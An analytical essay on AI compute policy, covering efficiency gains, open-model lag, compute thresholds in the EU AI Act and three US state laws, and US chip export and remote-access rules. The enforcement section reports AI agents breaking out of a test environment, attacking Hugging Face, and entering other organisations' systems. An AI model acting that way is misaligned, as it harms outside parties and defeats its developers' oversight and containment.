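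In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers without advanced chips could keep improving their models through new methods. They sorted innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute, and tested some of each on small language models of two sizes. The first kind, which includes a more efficient way of representing each word's position in a text, gave a combined compute saving of up to 3.5 times. Methods of the second kind made the small models worse, and matched the older method only as the models grew. They concluded that hardware restrictions may slow progress but can't stop all of it.

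Sanderson and colleagues' evidence supports a fairly modest version of that conclusion. A 3.5-fold saving is useful, but at a rate of threefold a year it amounts to little more than one year's progress. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, but its developers had a cluster of some 2,000 chips, and they class its mixture-of-experts design as a method that needs scale. They note that researchers often discover such methods in small experiments, so a group with few chips can have the idea without being able to benefit from it. Checking an idea can also take a large cluster. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

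A person with few chips doesn't need to invent anything if somebody else has published a small model that does the job. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines models with fewer than 30 billion weights. At 16 bits each, 30 billion weights fill 60 gigabytes of memory. Developers can store them less precisely, at four bits each, so that they fill 15 gigabytes, which a good home computer can hold. Puri, who works at RAND, used the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and found that the size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. The highest score on the leaderboard was 52%.

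Puri then estimated how much compute several kinds of crime and manipulation would take. He broke down past cases, including a disinformation campaign around the Brexit vote and an email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars, into the posts, images and voice messages a model would have to produce. Nearly all the campaigns would run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, the Nvidia chip in Kirchner's comparison, would exceed Puri's upper estimate for every campaign, and he says a buyer could find them on eBay for a few thousand dollars. He also measured ordinary uses such as protein prediction and call-centre transcription. These needed more compute than the campaigns, so a compute limit would stop them before it was low enough to stop the campaigns.

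Puri's simulation shows that the computing power is affordable, but it assumes that the models are good enough. He acknowledges that nobody has fully proved this, though he cites a study in which a model with seven billion weights was more politically persuasive than a human control group. His cases are frauds, extortion and propaganda, which people carried out before they had language models. They are a good argument against relying on compute rules for that sort of harm, but much weaker evidence about abilities that appeared only recently in the largest models.

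### How leaders stayed ahead

Cheaper training has not removed the leaders' advantage, because they have kept spending more. The Rosetta Stone data give a rough estimate of how much the added compute contributed. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods and data would have produced about 0.3 of that with compute held constant. The other 0.25 corresponds, at the average k, to a 4.5-fold yearly increase in training compute. The underlying estimates are uncertain, but this result is close to the fourfold yearly growth in the largest training runs.

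Leaders also spend more compute on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a test rose by 3 to 18 times a year, even as the price of any given score fell. When they held the test's cost constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast. For software repairs and mathematics, the difference was only 12% and 14%. They worry that if the best results keep getting more expensive, only people and organisations with large budgets will have them.

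### How far open-weight models trail, and what the figure hides

How soon the public can download a model with a given level of capability depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its earlier comparison found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. Since January 2026, the average has been four months and 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A one-month difference between two averages is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Both lags are far shorter than in the GPT-4 era. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

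The four-month open-weight lag is also much shorter than any wait in the table above. The companies that publish leading open models have far more than $5 million to spend, so the lag depends on what large developers choose to release and would lengthen quickly if they stopped releasing open models.

Open models can lag further behind closed ones on particular skills than they do on average. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at computer attack and defence as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026, with the newer GLM-5.3 as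 the best open model, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Cyber results are therefore weak evidence of how far open models trail in other areas, such as biology or persuasion.

*How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, compared public tests, whose questions developers can see and train for, with private ones. It found that the public tests understated, by almost a factor of two, how far open models lag. Part of that difference may arise because the people who maintain private tests often have to run open models through hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies sometimes run the models in a degraded form.

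A lag measured in months also doesn't show who can run the model. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up more than 300 gigabytes even when stored at four bits each. An organisation with a server could run it as soon as it came out, but someone with an ordinary laptop had to wait for a much smaller model of similar ability.

A lag is the time since a closed model reached the same score, not the distance to the best model available now. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) gives an example from June 2026 in *How far behind is open-source AI*. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a later version of the index Scher used, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

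A month later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. The leading American models averaged 76.2% on a task that involved turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, far ahead of K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. K3 was still the strongest open-weight model on these tests, and it helped the testers develop attacks without refusing.

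## What became of compute thresholds in law, 2025 to 2026

A law built around a FLOP threshold goes out of date quickly if later developers can match an old model within a year or two using a small fraction of its compute. The US federal government dropped its threshold on 20 January 2025, when President Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Cheaper training doesn't explain that decision. The Republican Party's platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, too late to influence it. The repeal therefore doesn't support the common claim that governments moved away from training thresholds after 2024 because they saw that such thresholds go out of date quickly.

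Elsewhere, lawmakers added thresholds. The EU kept its threshold of 10^25 operations and added two more, and California, New York and Illinois passed laws that apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The three states tied their heaviest duties to a company's revenue, so those duties fall on a few large developers instead of everyone who trains a big enough model.

| Law | FLOP trigger | Revenue or other trigger | Date |
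|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for mainly biological data) | None | October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23, as an indicator | Generates language, or turns text into images or video | Duties from 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25, as a presumption | None, but the Commission can also designate models below the figure | Duties from 2 August 2025 |
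| EU AI Act, modified model | A third of the original model's training compute | A different company makes the modification | Duties from 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Most duties 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |

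### The European figures

The AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which left developers to guess whether theirs qualified. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because the models below 10^23 in its list of examples came from academics and research non-profits, which it did not think the law should cover.

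The compute indicator can wrongly include or exclude a model. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an exceptionally versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

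Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who release the weights under a free licence and make no money from the model are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whose developers must also test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack.

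A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate chips long before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before training starts and report it to two significant figures. A developer that contests the classification must prove its case, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. Citing safeguards does not help the developer's case, because a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

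The developer has to prove that its model is less capable than "the most advanced models", the Act's benchmark for high-impact capabilities. That standard rises as the best models improve, while the compute threshold that triggers it does not. This reduces the problem of an outdated threshold, but only one model at a time and at the developer's expense.

The Commission's rule for modified models settles part of the argument about loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos raised. If the original developer trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, so a company can't stay under 10^25 FLOP by dividing the work into stages. A different company becomes responsible for a modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If it can't find or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model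 and a third of 10^23 for any other. These fallback limits can be much stricter. If a model was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that knows the figure can use up to 2 × 10^25 on changes before becoming responsible, while one that doesn't know it reaches the limit at about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the limit yet and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

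The Act's threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, although the Act obliges the Commission to amend the number when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A submission in the German Bundestag's lobby register had included a proposal to raise the figure to 10^26, on the grounds that 10^25 would cover less capable models than the law intended.

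### Three American states and the revenue test

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest law of its kind in the United States. The law defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

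Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a report on its website when it releases a model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Only large frontier developers must add the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing that risk, according to the bill's summary on CalMatters. The statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars in damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

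New York's RAISE Act originally had a test close to the one in SB 1047. It covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that this version adopts California's revenue test and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any after that. The law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York. From January 2027, their developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

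Illinois copied most of this in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies its main addition as a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. Large frontier developers need one from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and update those employees monthly (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California has since regulated the auditors, in two laws signed in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, developers there can still go without an audit, although having one can reduce their liability.

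The revenue test matters more as compute gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a handful in 2026 to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Under a compute threshold alone, the developers of all these models would owe every duty. With the revenue test, the lighter duties reach more companies as more can afford such a training run, but only large companies owe the frameworks and audits. The test looks like an adaptation to the access effect, but it could also come from the pressure to spare startups, which was already strong in the fight over SB 1047.

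None of the three laws has a formula for changing the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The think tank wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing body, define frontier models by their capabilities, which would bring back the measurement problems that led lawmakers to use compute.

### Regulating companies instead of models

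Dean Ball, the critic of thresholds who had written about decentralised training, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a more thorough change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argued that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. The paper was published in July 2025, before SB 53 became law. Ball was working at the White House by then, but he had written it before he took that job.

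One of their reasons is that training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Another is that a rule attached to one finished model misses risks that come from the company's wider conduct, such as how well it guards its research or how it uses unreleased systems. Governments already supervise banks and insurers as institutions instead of approving each loan or policy. A trigger such as total spending on AI research would also exempt small companies, and it would keep working if developers moved their spending from pre-training to reinforcement learning or inference.

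The state laws adopt about half of this. Most of their heavier duties, such as the frameworks and audits, apply to a company's general practices, but a company's revenue counts only once it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

A revenue threshold may miss a dangerous developer that is small or foreign. Revenue is an especially weak test of an AI startup, which can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a company with no revenue could afford one and would owe California only the lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would catch such a company more reliably. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's parent and sister companies, so a large group can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

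Crowell & Moring read the state laws as covering any developer, foreign or not, whose models are accessible to users in those states, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. Judging by V3, DeepSeek would fall outside the laws anyway, since that model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the state threshold. A spending test would probably miss a follower like this too, because followers spend little. The objection is therefore serious if the aim is to keep a capability from spreading, but it has less force against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which was to supervise the frontier.

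### One model under each rule

Suppose a company with $100 million in yearly revenue trains a chatbot with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $35 million at the same rental price. The old executive order would have required nothing, because the run is half its threshold. The three state laws don't apply either, and wouldn't even if the company earned $10 billion a year. The laws would apply if the company used another 6 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. It would then be a frontier developer and have to publish a report with each release, but its revenue would be too low to require a framework or, in Illinois, audits.

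In the EU, the same company has every duty in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models if it offers the chatbot there, whatever its revenue. The model's training compute is 500 times the indicator for a general-purpose model and five times the threshold for presuming systemic risk. The company has to notify the Commission before the run begins if it knows how much compute it will use, and it needs a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It must also draw up the documentation, copyright policy and data summary, test the model, manage its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Releasing the weights openly doesn't exempt it from any of these duties.

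The company could contest the classification, and by late 2026 it would have a reasonable case. If the largest runs have kept growing fourfold a year from 10^25 in 2023, they now use about 13 times as much compute as this one. The Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, along with its benchmark scores. If the company ignores the rules, the maximum fine is 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This company could therefore be fined up to €15 million, roughly a sixth of its revenue.

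### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models in the systemic-risk class. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then, and took the requests as a sign that it now expected developers to have their paperwork ready.

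Unreleased models were a harder test of the Act. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. The AI Office questioned both companies in October. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover a model still in testing, because its duties begin when a developer puts a model on the EU market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Act applies once a model escapes and affects that market. No court has ruled on this reading. The dispute doesn't depend on the size of the training run, and it supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that a rule attached to a finished model can miss risks in how a company works.

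Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had so far only asked for information and had found no breach, although Punto Informatico called the October requests an investigation. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which took place in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but her officials had learned of some from the press. She also said a formal investigation was a possible next step.

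California had less to enforce. SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it didn't cover the attack (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said leaving out such an attack was a mistake. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues 2026), a guide to carrying out California's law, still listed which companies it should cover among the choices the state had to make. Eight days later, California published recommendations for further legislation, including security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

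## US chip export rules from the AI Diffusion Rule to the remote-access rule

The US government dropped its FLOP threshold in January 2025 but kept regulating chips, rewriting the rules several times in two years. BIS introduced a worldwide rationing system and then declined to enforce it. It restricted and then allowed a chip that Nvidia had made for China, licensed sales of a much faster chip, and in November 2026 limited how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. All these rules limit the chips a country or company can use, whatever the size of its training runs.

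### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Until then, sellers had needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies operated. The new rule extended the requirement to the whole world but exempted some buyers, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could still get chips without a licence. Buyers in China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect to be refused a licence.

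All other countries were in a middle tier, which included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. BIS would normally approve sales to each of these countries until that country reached its cap on total computing power, measured in TPP. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this to the rationing that the Allies adopted in the First World War, and describes importers within each country racing for the same quota.

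Small orders were exempt, so a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A Polish company that wanted 5,000 H100s (79 million TPP) would have had to compete for Poland's quota or persuade BIS to approve it as a "validated end user". With that status, a middle-tier company could have more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed to its entire country. American and allied companies could get a version of the status that was valid almost worldwide, but only if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

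Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the announcement came amid protests from industry and American allies. Cheaper training does not seem to have influenced the decision.

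The older licence requirements stayed in force, and BIS added guidance, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarises. BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American rules. It also told suppliers to treat it as a warning sign if a data centre trained models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve military intelligence or weapons programmes. The guidance did not ban this work, and Chinese companies went on renting chips abroad for the next eighteen months.

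### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip Lin and Heim had wanted to control. In July it changed its mind and said it would grant the licences.

In January 2026 BIS went much further. It began reviewing licence applications for chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which by Lin and Heim's figures is 6.7 times that of the H20, a chip the government had restricted nine months earlier.

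BIS published the conditions in the Federal Register (2026). Sales to China must not use up manufacturing capacity that would otherwise supply American customers. For each chip model, the number shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the country.

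Records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee show that the US approved about 880,000 chips for export to China, including H200s and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Under the volume cap, Chinese buyers could receive all 880,000 only if American customers took at least 1.76 million of the same models. Actual sales may have been far below what the licences allowed, since a US official called H200 exports to China "minimal" in July 2026. Lawmakers still objected to the approvals, partly because the Pentagon had identified some of the buyers as having ties to the Chinese military.

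### What the remote-access rule requires

The 2023 rules barred sellers from exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but most people in the industry thought that Chinese companies could still rent time on chips owned by others. Data centres grew quickly in the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore. Chinese technology companies now lease about 65% of the capacity there, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times.

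BIS restricted this business with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, before public comment, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. When it announced the rule, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that government departments disagreed about issuing it.

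A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States that it knows gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Covered companies are those headquartered in China, Macau or any of the 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The total includes all the chips at one site and at any "linked" sites that share work as a single system, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

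In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company, so the checks have to cover that use too.

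These duties still apply after a chip is sold. An operator that later takes on Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence of its own, even if it had no part in importing the hardware. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS promises to review applications case by case but has not said how it will decide.

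The rule has two large gaps. Companies may provide any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products, videos or other content for users, as long as the system generates nothing new and someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have never been exported. A Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts that BIS will address this.

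BIS also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the sales every month. The requirement brings the number of countries where shipments need a licence to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The United Arab Emirates, which was in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule, has had better terms since July 2026, with a presumption of approval for most applications for sales there.

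The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and foreign manufacturers make. Those manufacturers now have fewer ways to certify that such a chip isn't a controlled AI chip. TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk.

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on exports of model weights. Both the old and new rules limit total computing power, measured in TPP, but the old limits depended mainly on where the buyer was, while the new limit on renting depends on who uses the chips.

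### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. According to the National Law Review (2026), a data centre exceeds the limit with 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

To find out how large a model a Chinese company could train without a licence, divide 12 million by 16 bits. That gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second. Training runs do not reach the peak speed, so assume that the chips achieve 40% of it. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds:

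7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a quarter of the European threshold. But the limit is on speed, so the company can reach a higher total by waiting longer.

| Time on 12 million TPP at 40% of peak speed | Training compute | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | |
| 127 days | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3, by rule of thumb |
| 1 year and 3 weeks | 10^25 FLOP | EU threshold for systemic risk |
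| 10.6 years | 10^26 FLOP | Threshold in the three American state laws |

With eight-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of V3's training, the chips could run up to twice as fast, halving these times. A company could therefore train a model like V3 within the limit in two to four months, though it would be using 2026 chips to produce a 2024 model. DeepSeek's actual cluster of 2,048 H800s was about 2.7 times over the limit. The 512 H800s it used to train R1 from V3 were under the limit, as are two of the 352-chip units, counted together, that it uses to serve V3 to the public.

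Regulating capacity has practical advantages over regulating training runs. A supplier can count chips and read rental contracts without knowing what the tenant is computing, so nobody has to trust a developer's reported training compute. A capacity limit also covers inference, unlike a training threshold. BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models.

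But the limit as written may allow a company to rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. These chips would be nearly useless for training unless the company linked the sites, which would then count as one. Answering users' questions, however, requires little communication between sites. Morrison Foerster already suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers.

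Unlike a dollar or FLOP threshold, this limit is not weakened by better hardware, because BIS counts TPP rather than chips, and a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. Better algorithms do weaken it. If they cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold each year, a 90-day run at the limit in November 2028 will match the performance of a 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP run today. To hold capability constant, BIS would have to reduce the limit to about 250 H100s after one year and 84 after two. A limit of 84 H100s would cover ordinary businesses with ten or eleven servers.

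### How much compute the rule could remove

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. They made up about a third of the chips in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, or the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. These estimates come from ChinaTalk's own model, which it calls illustrative, and its previous estimate, in April, was more than a third of all China's compute. Most of the overseas capacity that researchers can trace to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, so a few licence decisions could determine most of the rule's effect.

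ChinaTalk measures that effect as the number of months by which the rule delays Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute. In its model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that BIS blocks adds a little over a month's delay by the end of 2028. If the relationship is roughly linear, BIS would have to block around half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. That is plausible but far from certain. The estimated delay is in compute, and ChinaTalk expects the gap between the two countries' best models to be narrower because followers can use distillation.

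The recommender exemption might undo much of this. The operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance needs a lot of computing power to recommend videos, but it also develops advanced AI models, and the same chips can do both. BIS will have to find out how the chips are being used, which a limit on capacity was supposed to make unnecessary.

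The rule is also hard to reconcile with the government's decisions about sales. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Yet the 880,000 chips approved for Chinese buyers would, if they all arrived, replace nearly three quarters of the rented pool that the new rule restricts. Rented chips are often newer than the H200, and ChinaTalk cites an analysis that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell generation in six leading Chinese models. Even so, by allowing sales while restricting rentals, the government gives up most of its control over the chips sold, because an American or Malaysian provider can cut off a customer's access to rented chips but not to chips the customer owns in China.

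Politics may be part of the explanation. When the rule came out, Nvidia was in a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under criminal investigation for alleged diversion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. ChinaTalk says the Commerce Department was under pressure to act. About a week later, Nvidia reinstated Huang with President Trump's help, and ChinaTalk doubted whether the department would enforce the rule. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would apply the rule worldwide.

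### Whether BIS can regulate a service

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS said that renting out computing power is not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It confirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). More recently, BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale thinks this makes it unclear whether BIS had the power to issue every part of the remote-access rule.

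BIS's authority is clearest when a supplier ships new chips, because BIS regulates chip exports and has long attached conditions about end users. Its authority is less certain over chips already in place. BIS argues that an operator who changes from permitted to prohibited customers "transfers" the chips within the country, although they have not moved. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. An operator that could defeat the transfer argument in court might still comply, because BIS could refuse to let it buy more chips.

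BIS also claims that some of this business was already illegal. It says the 2023 ban on exports "for an entity" in China covered a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it invites companies that broke the ban to report themselves. The National Law Review mocks BIS for presenting a new rule as one that had existed for years. The wording of the 2023 rule gives the claim some support, and the claim covers only a main user, so it does not flatly contradict the warning BIS gave in 2025. But companies had good reason to rely on the older opinions. Nvidia had recently told operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. An operator that rented 49% of its 100,000 H100s to Chinese customers would comply with that instruction but exceed the new limit about 65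 times over.

### The argument that controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers

Huang has argued for years that bans help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In 2025 he said that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" and that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they will write their software for them and come to depend on an American supplier. Otherwise they will buy from Huawei and others, and their money will pay for better Chinese chips, which those companies can then export. The administration's case-by-case licensing of the H200 fits this strategy because it offers China a good chip but withholds the best ones.

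Nvidia has a financial interest in arguing that export controls help Chinese chipmakers, but that does not make the argument wrong. A company that has lost access to foreign chips has a stronger reason to buy domestic ones. How much difference the extra demand makes is uncertain. China's push for its own chips is older than the controls, so its government might have supported Huawei even if Nvidia had been free to sell. Chinese manufacturers also lack the best chipmaking equipment, whose export the United States and its allies restrict separately, and money alone does not quickly solve that problem. Supporters of controls can add that every H200 sold helps Chinese AI developers now, whereas a domestic replacement might take years.

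The argument for selling American chips to China also depends on China continuing to rely on them. If China's government would replace them as soon as it could, sales would give its developers more compute in the meantime and gain the United States little lasting influence. If most Chinese developers would choose to stay with Nvidia, sales would take customers from Huawei, and controls would send them back. There is little direct evidence about which is true.

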